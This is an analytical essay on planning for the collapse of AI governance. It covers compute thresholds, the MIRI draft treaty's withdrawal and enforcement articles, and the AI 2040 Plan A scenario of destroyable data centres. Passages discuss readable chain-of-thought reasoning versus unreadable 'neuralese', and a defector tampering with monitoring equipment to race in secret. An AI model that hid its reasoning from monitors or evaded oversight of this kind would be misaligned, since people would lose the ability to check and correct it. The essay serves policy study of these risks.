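# Planning for the collapse of AI governance: what to preserve, what to make reversible, and what cannot be recovered

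## What it means for AI rules to collapse and be restored

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and international understandings meant to control how people build and use advanced AI. Most authors in the field ask which rules to adopt. A few ask what must still exist after the rules fail for anyone to restore them. The rules could fail because, for example, a government leaves an agreement, a company drops a pledge, or an inspection agency runs out of money.

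The answer turns on what the rules consist of. A *governance regime* is the rules together with the bodies, records and habits that make them work, and its parts can survive or perish separately:

- The legal text. It costs nothing to keep, though it goes stale.
- Institutions: an agency or secretariat with a mandate, a budget and a right to enter buildings.
- Verification equipment, such as cameras, seals, power meters and monitoring software. (*Verification* is the means by which parties check that others keep the rules.)
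- Trained people. Someone who can look at a data centre's power log and see that something is off took years to learn it, and the companies under inspection would happily hire that person.
- Records of where the controlled items are and what their owners did with them. Inspectors build these up day by day, and a gap in them is hard to fill later.
- Political support, meaning officials and voters who want the rules enough to pay for them. Nobody can put this in a warehouse, and without it the other five are of little use.

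*Breakdown* occurs when a regime stops constraining the actors its makers meant to constrain. A *lapse* is the period from breakdown until someone restores the rules. *Reinstatement* means restoring the rules, in their old form or a new one.

How a regime breaks down has a lot of influence on what survives. Withdrawal is fairly orderly because a party invokes the exit clause and gives notice, so the others know when it will leave. Expiry is more orderly still, since the agreement sets the date from the start and the parties can archive the records beforehand. In an open violation, a party stays in the agreement but breaks it publicly. The inspectors may still have their jobs and files, but the other parties must choose between enforcing the rule and pretending it still holds.

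Secret violation is worse for the records. The rule breaks down before anyone but the violator knows, and once the cheating is discovered, inspectors have to doubt years of files they had trusted. Rules can also collapse slowly, as staff leave, budgets shrink and the authority stops imposing fines. This kind of collapse has no announcement or date, and officials can easily deny it because the rule is still on the books.

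An AI agreement can end in law while its inspections and records survive, as an invented case shows. In 2028 two countries agree that neither will build an AI system using more than a fixed amount of computing, and a joint inspectorate counts the specialised chips in both, a million in all. Three years later one government gives notice and leaves, which legally ends the agreement. But the inspectorate has money for another eighteen months, and the departing government lets it keep counting because it wants its neighbour to see that it is not racing. The logs are stored in a vault in a third country. When an election brings in a government that wants to restore the limit, its negotiators need little more than a signature.

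Suppose instead that neither country leaves the treaty. Both governments praise it every year while its budget shrinks. Inspectors take jobs at chip firms, no one replaces the broken cameras, and no one counts the chips for two years. When the governments become worried again, a recount finds 950,000 chips, and nobody knows whether the owners scrapped, sold or hid the other 50,000. This second regime never legally ended, but it is probably harder to restore than the first, because a new agreement can't recover the two years of missing records.

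### Chips, weights and breakout time

Whether 50,000 missing chips matter depends on how much computing they can do. *Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialised AI chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. The size of a training run is measured in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. If each missing chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers get 40 per cent of that in practice, 50,000 of them wired together can do 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under six days and 10²⁶ in about 58.

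Those two totals come from real rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recounts that the EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models in its "systemic risk" class above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, set reporting duties above 10²⁶ FLOP. So in the invented case, whoever holds the missing chips could pass the EU's threshold within a week, given electricity, data and engineers. *Breakout time* is how long a party that abandons the rules needs to build what the rules forbade. It would be months for the owner of a hidden cluster who has to assemble a team, and years for a state that has to build a chip factory first.

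Training an AI system is the long computation that sets its *model weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system. Running the system means using those numbers to produce answers, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the system. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. After a breakdown, a limit on training therefore does little about a system whose weights have already leaked.

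Much the same chips can be used to train AI models and to serve them to customers. The owner of a data centre that only serves customers while an agreement holds could therefore start a training run the week after the agreement ends. Scholefield and colleagues note that specialists disagree about whether a threshold should count only the main training run or also later improvement and everyday use.

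Even so, most of the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed target training compute. One reason is that more training compute has tended to produce more capable systems, a pattern known as "scaling laws", and more capable systems can do more harm. The other is that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase they take from Girish Sastry and colleagues. Large clusters need buildings and power that outsiders can find. Few firms make the chips, so a supplier can refuse a buyer, and inspectors can count the chips. Ideas about how to train models better and files of model weights have none of these properties.

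Compute is still a rough proxy for danger, and proposals focus on chips mainly because the alternatives are worse. Sara Hooker, whose critique Scholefield and colleagues cite, objects that scaling laws are patterns in past data that are not guaranteed to hold. Regulators could instead base rules on what a system can do, but the tests for that are immature. Small changes in how a tester words a question can change the results a lot, and the UK's testing institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Other measures, such as the design of the model or the quality of its data, are even harder to assess.

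A fixed compute threshold restored unchanged after a lapse would be much weaker than before, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Proposals address this with regular reviews, once a year in one draft treaty and as often as every couple of months in the view of the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. During a lapse, nobody holds these reviews. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year (a simplifying assumption), a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP restored after three years would permit systems that needed eight times as much compute when the lapse began.

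### What exists in December 2026

Of the AI rules that could collapse today, the companies' own are the least binding. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have tested their models for some dangerous capabilities and included such tests in their risk policies. The companies wrote these policies and can withdraw them with a management decision and a new document on a website.

National testing institutes have a more durable resource in their staff, who know how to examine frontier models (the most capable models of their time). By early 2025 the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up such institutes or similar bodies. The obvious danger is that they lose this expertise slowly, since a finance ministry can cut an institute's budget and staff without closing it.

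The strongest powers on the list belong to the European Union. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and, since August 2026, fine the companies. Removing these powers would take new legislation, but the Commission could use them less without it. In the United States, the binding rules specific to frontier developers come from the states. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state legislature could repeal it, or Congress could override it.

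The main federal instrument is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). It is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, lists the four layers of oversight the signatories promised: technical controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and enforces repairs. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

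The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the month, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). Nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls are to cover, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 that drew on the American site Semafor.

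Of the parts of a regime, the Accord so far has only a page of text, a schedule and some political support. If it collapsed before Christmas, it would leave almost nothing behind. If the companies keep to the schedule, by February auditors will have started work inside six firms and there may be some written standards. These could outlast the Accord.

General law, by contrast, does not depend on any AI rule. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. The agency could continue that investigation whether or not the Accord survives.

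In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls this a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

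Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent described a further understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how that would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

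US-China talks on AI may already have lapsed and resumed once. *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (IANS) relays an account in which official talks resumed in May 2026 after a gap that began in 2024. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), written in late September, says the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Both can be right if Roytburg was counting only the new format. If the first account is correct, the two governments restarted only conversation, but they did so without a treaty to return to.

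No binding international limit on frontier AI exists. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap chips or training runs. The British government hopes to win support for an AI "compact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising Politico's reporting, few people know what form the compact would take, and it would need American and Chinese consent.

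### Planning for an agreement that nobody has signed

Most plans for a breakdown therefore concern an agreement that nobody has made yet. This weakens the plans, because planners have to guess the terms, the parties and the state of the technology, but it also lets them include precautions that only work if taken early. In the invented case, the inspectors could tell that 50,000 chips were missing only because someone had counted the million at the start.

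Anyone who plans for a breakdown has to decide what to stockpile, what to make reversible, and what to accept as lost, and the proposals differ mostly in how they decide this. The parties can stockpile what they would need to restore the rules, such as draft treaty text, monitoring equipment, or, as in the invented case, a vault of logs and eighteen months of pay for inspectors. They can make some measures reversible, for instance by keeping chips under seal so that they can release them if the danger passes, or by setting up new data centres so that the other side can disable them if the deal fails. They also have to accept that some things cannot be recovered. If the holder of the 50,000 chips spent those two years training a system, inspectors might later find the chips, but they could not make the engineers forget what they had learned or prove that no copy of the weights remained.

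## Taking away the means to race before a state can leave

A breakdown does little harm if the state that abandons the rules has no AI chips and no factory to make them. The other states could then spend years persuading it to come back. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full agreement meant to leave a departing state in that position. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff think that *superintelligence*, AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would probably lead to human extinction if built with today's methods. The agreement would halt the development of superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist yet.

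The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and developers may use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. The weights of many such models are already public, so the parties can't stop people from using them, but they can hope to stop large modifications.

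These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody can predict a new system's capabilities before training it.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is of little use for banned training. Owners keep their chips and may still run existing models. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the parties can cap yearly production so that nobody stockpiles chips for a breakout.

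To keep these limits from weakening, the draft also restricts research into training general-purpose systems more efficiently, spreading training over many hidden sites, and designing and manufacturing better AI chips. It does not restrict narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs the arrangement by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body keeps the registers, coordinates inspections and adjusts the technical limits. Either Council member can veto the Technical Body's actions.

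### What Article XV asks of a state that leaves

Article XV contains the withdrawal terms and begins by giving the agreement unlimited duration. Many arms-control treaties have the same provision, but it does little to keep states from leaving. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also had unlimited duration, and the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

A state may withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the agreement's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must then give the others 12 months' notice, the same as under the Outer Space Treaty and longer than the 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

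Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar compute limit but recommends only four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to withdraw in time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Finke's notice period therefore protects the state that leaves, whereas the 12 months in the MIRI draft protect the remaining states by giving them time to make sure the leaver can't race.

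Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements for those 12 months have little precedent. The departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must either send all its monitored chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad, to a custodian that the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them under supervision. In the invented case, the government that gave notice kept its chips and let inspectors go on counting them. Article XV would require it to export or disable them during the notice period.

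Even after a state has done all this, Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against it on credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or is about to start. The article applies to states inside and outside the agreement. Except in emergencies, the parties are to try milder measures first, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the facility. The attacker must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat has ended. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards.

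Another clause, in the definitions, makes Article XII easier to invoke. The parties must assume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. So a former member that trained a large model purely for commercial use would, in the parties' view, give them grounds to act.

### Would a state hand over its chips first?

A small or medium-sized state might ship its advanced chips abroad if the United States and China both told it to. MIRI argued in a follow-up post in November 2025 that most countries with many of these chips depend heavily on trade with one or both powers. Such a country would have a hard time refusing.

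It is much harder to believe that the United States or China would hand over its chips in order to leave. The orderly exit in Article XV suits almost no government. A government that leaves because it wants to race needs its chips more than anything else it owns. If it merely finds the inspections tiresome, it would do better to stay and object than to lose every large data centre in the country.

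That may be the intention, since Scher and colleagues say the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal" because other states might follow the first one that left to race. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists orderly withdrawal among the alternatives to military conflict. The clause would also give the other states some warning. If a state gave notice in January and had moved no chips by March, the others would know the withdrawal was not orderly and would have most of a year to respond.

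But the alarm goes off only if the state gives notice. A government willing to breach Article XV by keeping its chips could also skip the notice, expel the inspectors and start training. The draft leaves data centres where they are, with their current owners and within reach of the local police. Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for detecting secret violations do nothing to prevent open ones, and they rely on export controls and enforcement to deal with those.

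The Council's voting rule adds a smaller problem. The departing state's chips must go to a custodian that the Executive Council approves, and the Council acts by consensus. Neither Article III, which sets up the Council, nor Article XV suspends a member's vote when it gives notice of withdrawal. A departing United States or China could therefore block every proposed custodian for its own chips. It would still have to disable them, but it could argue about custody for months first. An earlier version of Article XV, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, required approval from an international agency instead. Moving that power to the two governments probably makes the treaty easier for them to sign and harder to enforce against them.

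For the United States and China, the two states that matter most, the agreement's guarantee is force or the fear of it. Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and spell out the Protective Actions so that nobody misjudges the consequences. Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They also discuss North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), built nuclear weapons and endured heavy sanctions. None of these targets had anything like the military power of the United States or China, and North Korea, the only one with nuclear weapons, was not forced to give them up.

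Article XII also offers less protection against escalation than it seems to. Parties promise not to treat a proportionate Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate. That promise would still restrain the remaining parties, but a state that has left would no longer be bound by it and could retaliate if attacked.

Such a strong threat could make states more likely to violate the agreement. Finke argues that a state is more inclined to break an agreement when it sees no acceptable way out, and that this happens sooner if the other signatories can't switch off its chips. In that situation, Finke expects mainly reputation to hold great powers to the deal. Disputes over whether a withdrawal was valid can add to the tension. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate. The MIRI draft avoids part of such disputes because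 Article XII applies whether or not the target is still a member.

When a reader called the withdrawal terms undercooked, one of the drafters replied that the team had no particular expertise in this area, expected long negotiations over it, and did not have much confidence in the specific terms. He put more weight on the incentives to stay. If world leaders are frightened of superintelligence, he argued, leaving will be unattractive whatever Article XV contains, because members will get supervised access to chips while outsiders will get none or risk having their projects disrupted.

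This is a reasonable account of why states would join and stay, but it depends on leaders remaining afraid of superintelligence. The most dangerous withdrawal is by a government that no longer believes in the danger, perhaps after an election, or that has come to fear a rival's superintelligence more than superintelligence itself. According to MIRI's follow-up post, a state that thinks it can finish building superintelligence before anyone stops it may "dash for the finish line", and others that have their own chips and doubt they can stop it may drop the rules and race too.

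### Putting the chips where the others can reach them

The order of events would matter less if the remaining states did not need the leaver's cooperation. The commentary on Article XV lists some ways to arrange that, though the draft itself does not require them:

- Both governments could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips.
- Manufacturers could build in a lock that needs regular approval from several countries. If a state withdrew, the others would stop renewing the licence and its chips would stop working.
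- The parties could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left.

The body of the draft already includes remote deactivation among the possible monitoring tools, but it gives that power to the Executive Council, where the departing state may have a veto. A switch that each side controls alone has no such weakness. (A separate proposal, mutually assured compute destruction, applies the same logic to newly built data centres.)

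Switches and licences need chips that resist tampering by a state, which do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop good versions, and think owners could then refit already-tracked chips in another year or two. Until then, a government with physical possession of the chips and a year to study them might well find a way around these controls.

Placing chips abroad needs no new technology. If, for example, a third of China's AI chips were in Kazakhstan and a third of America's were in Iceland, a state that withdrew would have to abandon its chips there or take them by force. The host would have to be strong enough to refuse its larger neighbour and trusted enough that neither owner feared a seizure on a pretext, and few countries are both. This option also wouldn't help much with chip factories, which take years to build and are much harder to move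 than servers, so the owners could still make new chips at home. Even so, it comes closest to taking away the means to race before a state can leave, because the chips would already be abroad when the state decided.

### Why the draft keeps the chips

The drafters could have avoided most of these difficulties by eliminating AI chips altogether. Scher and colleagues consider this option and write that if the parties decommissioned the existing chips and their supply chain, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the infrastructure for a breakout.

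They do not derive the figure, but the supply chain makes it plausible. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of advanced logic chips, and two or three firms dominate production of the specialised memory. A state would have to replace all of them, and the construction would be hard to hide. Countries whose engineers had run such factories would presumably rebuild faster than newcomers. The estimate assumes that nobody finds a way to train powerful systems on far less hardware.

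With the chips in place, a state could break the limits very quickly. Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two thresholds, and when the authorities should have each size registered after the agreement begins:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
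| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

The most dangerous clusters are also the easiest to find, since a site with 100,000 chips draws as much power as a small city. The last row of the table assumes a worse outcome than the treaty text, which gives the parties 120 days to locate and register every cluster above the 16-chip line. At the same rate, the largest cluster in the table would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the legal limit, in about 12 days. Building superintelligence might take research that the draft forbids as well as a training run past the threshold, and nobody knows how long that would take. But the other parties could not safely count on having more than weeks or months.

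Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips. People could then go on using existing AI systems, which Scher and colleagues consider safe and valuable. Access to chips also gives countries a reason to join, much as access to civilian nuclear technology does under the NPT, and governments are more likely to accept monitored data centres than the destruction of an industry. Because they think inspectors can find the chips and verify how owners use them, they do not think the longer breakout time clearly justifies giving up these benefits. They acknowledge that they may not have found the best balance between political viability and effectiveness.

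The argument is stronger against cheating than against leaving. Good monitoring would reveal within hours that a state had restarted its clusters for training, but it would not give the others any more time to respond. The authors' optimism depends on a second condition, "political will for enforcement", which they apply to rogue states. If the chips were gone, the parties would have years for sanctions, negotiation and perhaps a change of government in the state that left, but while the chips exist they might have to decide about sabotage or air strikes within weeks. The decision to keep the chips is therefore a large part of why the draft relies so heavily on force.

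The draft contains some measures between the two extremes. Where inspectors can't verify what chips are doing, the owners must power them off, although a state could power them on again after leaving. The cap on production would do more over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and strict limits on replacement would shrink the stock without destroying working machines. But the cap is optional and leaves room for "modest expansion". The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment, which can move between members only if the whole Council agrees, because a state might otherwise join, build up an industry and then withdraw.

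### Ending the halt without anyone leaving

Some critics accept that governments should control the race but want AI development to continue slowly under supervision. They object that the MIRI plan doesn't explain how the halt would end and safe development begin. A defender replied that the plan sets up a governing body with the power to change the rules. This body could permit a more powerful system once developers made a credible case that it was safe, and its officials would by then know far more than anyone drafting criteria today. The critics answered that this would bring the world back to their own plan, but with less safety research done in the meantime, because the halt restricts work on more capable models.

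The text supports the defender on procedure, since the Council can amend any part of the agreement and must hold a review conference every three years. The Technical Body can also authorise individual training runs above the ban, such as those for medical technology or safety testing, unless a Council member objects. The critics have a point on substance. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, such as a years-long record of solving problems in making AI systems do what their makers intend, expert consensus that the methods work, and a globally monitored development project. But these conditions are not binding, because they are in the accompanying report and not in the articles.

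That gap makes withdrawal more likely. Finke distinguishes between ending an agreement because it has done its job and leaving it before then, and argues that designers should make the first easier and the second rarer. The MIRI draft makes both hard. Requiring consensus protects the limits against a temporary loss of resolve, but it also lets either government keep them in force after the other has concluded that the danger has passed. If American officials came to believe that the problem was solved and Chinese officials did not, the Americans could keep waiting or give notice under Article XV and start dismantling their own data centres.

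## Building new computing power that can be destroyed if the deal fails

The MIRI draft leaves existing data centres in place and lets the parties cap the production of new chips. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China would instead build far more computing power than they have now, but each would put it where the other could destroy it. If the deal failed, both would drop back to roughly the amount they had before signing.

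The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story. It assumes that the American government makes good choices throughout while other countries pursue their own interests, as Scott Alexander, who wrote part of Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The group puts the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from late July.

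In the story, AI companies would have built superintelligence in 2030 if nobody had stepped in. Instead, the two governments agree to prevent an *intelligence explosion*, meaning very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. They track down about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres that both can inspect. Companies must publish how they train their models. The governments jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, when they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems then spend several years researching how to make more powerful ones safe, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

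The plan could have called for a longer pause, but Alexander writes that the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. The plan therefore aims to get what is needed from the deal within a decade or two. It also aims to leave the world no worse off than before if the deal collapses, which is why the data centres are exposed.

### Why a slowdown would include more compute

Building more computers is a strange way to slow AI down, but the main reason given for it is that safer methods are often less efficient, so they need more computing power to get the same results. This extra requirement is called a "safety tax".

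Many current models, for example, write out their reasoning in words (a "chain of thought"), which people can read for signs of trouble. Developers may switch to models that reason in strings of numbers no human can read, known as "neuralese", to get more out of each chip. Under Plan A, the governments could ban neuralese. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a readable model needed ten times as much compute for the same ability, a growing stock of chips would cover the difference in a year or two. With a fixed stock, everything would go ten times slower.

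His estimate fits the plan's growth rates only for the first few years. Tom Davidson quotes those rates in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the most detailed critique of this part of the plan. From 2030 to 2033 the world's compute grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes around 17 months. From 2034 growth slows to between 25 and 100 per cent a year, and the same increase takes three to ten years. Regulators who discovered in 2036 that they needed a safety method that uses a great deal of compute might have to wait years for the chips.

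Compute is also easier to guard than algorithms. Since companies publish their research under Plan A, a *covert project* (secret AI development that the agreement forbids) could copy their new methods but not their chips. Plan A therefore aims for progress to come mostly from compute. Kokotajlo adds that a government can switch off or destroy a data centre, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to go wrong than larger versions of familiar ones, because a new design can break the safety techniques that worked on the old one.

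More chips make the inspectors' job harder. Suppose a covert project becomes dangerous once it has 100 units of compute. Inspectors then have to account for 99 per cent of the world's compute if the total is 10,000 units, and 99.99 per cent if it is a million. The paper acknowledges that this limits how much the parties can safely build.

The larger problem arises if the deal breaks down, because everyone could then race with far more compute than before. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and perhaps a month away in 2033. Davidson calls the accumulated compute "dry tinder". The proposed remedy is *mutually assured compute destruction* (MACD), in which each side can destroy the other's new compute if the deal fails.

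### How the destruction would work

MACD covers only what the parties build after the deal begins. The steps are roughly these:

1. The governments agree how much compute each may keep if the deal fails. They set this reserve aside in *cold storage*, where neither side threatens it.
2. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China builds its own in Canada, on the American border.
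3. The American chips work only while they keep receiving coded "continue" messages from China. The Chinese chips need the same from the United States.
4. New chip factories and robots go into special economic zones, which the rival can destroy as easily as the data centres.
5. If the deal fails, each side stops sending its messages and moves to seize the other's sites. The owner's staff wreck the chips before they leave, so that the enemy doesn't capture them.
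6. Both countries go back to their reserves.

The data centres would go in Mongolia because the United States could not hope to defend it against China. If the deal failed, American engineers could only wreck the machines and go home, so the chips would be destroyed without anyone dropping a bomb. If the data centres were in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, China would have to fire missiles at them, which could easily start a world war. If they were far from both countries, the two sides might fight over them, one might seize and hold them, or neither might go to the trouble of destroying them.

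Plan A's sites work because nobody could keep an invader out, whereas the third-country sites that MIRI considered need a host strong enough to refuse its larger neighbour. If engineers can reliably destroy the chips before an invader reaches them, invading early gains nothing, so leaving the sites exposed should do the owner little harm while the deal holds.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that either the "continue" messages or the foreign sites might be enough, but he recommends both because they have different weaknesses. Cutting off a code hurts nobody, but someone might find a way to fake the code. Sending troops into Mongolia is crude but hard to circumvent. The two methods also face different political objections. Some people said that no American government would put its data centres in Mongolia, while others thought politicians would never trust a self-destruct mechanism that they couldn't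 understand.

Canadians might object to hosting huge Chinese installations that American troops could one day overrun. If so, Kokotajlo suggests finding another country. He expects several to be interested, since a host would gain jobs and perhaps a share of the data centres. It would also gain leverage, because the machines would be within its reach too. He concedes that the parties would therefore have to negotiate who may destroy what, and he thinks the talks could well fail over it.

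Factories and robots would have to be exposed too, because a country that lost its data centres but kept its chip factories could soon replace them. If it also lost the factories but kept billions of robots, the robots could build new factories. Alexander's separate reason for the zones is that the parties could monitor AI-driven growth inside them and keep either country from outgrowing the other. But Davidson expects the zones to contain the vast majority of the physical economy by the late 2030s, and all of that share would be exposed.

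Kokotajlo describes three situations in which a government might carry out the destruction: a rival openly starts an intelligence explosion and ignores every threat, a rival stops letting others see into its data centres, or the two countries start fighting over something else, such as Taiwan. So a dispute unrelated to AI could lead to the destruction of most of the world's AI chips. The proposal accepts that risk because the alternative is a wartime race with all of those chips still running.

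### What would be left in cold storage

How the reserve is divided determines what each country gets back, and so what it stands to gain or lose from the destruction of the new computing power. Under the proposal, each country's share would be proportional to the computing power it had before the deal. In Davidson's Forethought essay, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. Their shares of the compute in cold storage would be 80, 8 and 12 per cent.

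Suppose the world had 100 units of compute before the deal and the reserve is also 100 units. Davidson estimates from the plan's figures that compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, to about a million units.

| | Share in 2040 | Share of reserve | Units before destruction | Units after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% | 350,000 | 80 |
| China | 20% | 8% | 200,000 | 8 |
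| Others | 45% | 12% | 450,000 | 12 |

Before the destruction China has a little more than one unit for every two American ones. Afterwards it has one for every ten.

Suppose the United States breaks the deal in 2040. If China does nothing, it is behind but still has 200,000 units to race with. If it destroys the American data centres, it loses its own as well and falls much further behind in relative terms. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would probably harm China's chances of winning the race. The other countries would do even worse, since they start with more compute than the United States and end with less than a sixth as much.

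If China were the one to break the deal, the United States would also lose nearly everything, but it would end up with ten times China's compute rather than less than twice as much. An American threat to destroy the new computing power is therefore easier to believe than a Chinese one, so the deal restrains China better than it restrains the United States.

The governments could fix this by dividing the reserve more evenly, but then the United States probably wouldn't sign. Davidson worries that Plan A already helps China too much. It nearly closes the gap in compute and, because companies publish their methods, the gap in algorithms too. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. The lopsided reserve restores the American lead, at least in chips, which removes much of China's reason to press the button.

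China does have one reason left, which the ratio doesn't show. If the US had 80 units and China had 8, neither could manage a sudden intelligence explosion. Davidson estimates that with the 2040 stock of chips intact, an explosion that would otherwise take a year could take as little as a day. A Chinese leader who was terrified of what the Americans were about to build might well prefer being ten times behind in a slow race to being half as strong in one that was nearly over.

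The amounts in the table also show that the destruction would have to be almost complete. If one per cent of the 2040 chips survived, that would be 10,000 units, a hundred times the whole world's reserve. If only one chip in ten thousand were kept back in a warehouse or carried out during the retreat, the surviving chips would still equal the reserve. These figures assume that the reserve stays at its original size while everything else grows. The parties could agree on a larger reserve, but that would leave both sides with more computing power to race with.

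The parties could also keep a reserve of things that are useful but not dangerous. One proposal is to store the weights of models built with expensive safe methods, along with large numbers of special chips that have a safe model's weights fixed in the circuitry. Such a chip can run only that model, so nobody could use it to train a new one. After a breakdown, hospitals and tax offices could keep their AI services running, while companies that wanted to race would have very little they could use to train new systems.

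### Noticing and acting in time

Davidson's first worry is that the accumulated compute could let a defector finish an intelligence explosion in days or weeks, in which case inspectors who needed several days to notice might be too late. In his sketch, a government would first tamper with the monitoring equipment and then start the forbidden research in secret, copying the weights and new methods to safety as it went. Meanwhile it would prepare to defend its own data centres and to destroy its rival's the moment anyone found out. Even if the rival then destroyed every machine in Mongolia, the defector would start the next race with a better AI system than anyone else had.

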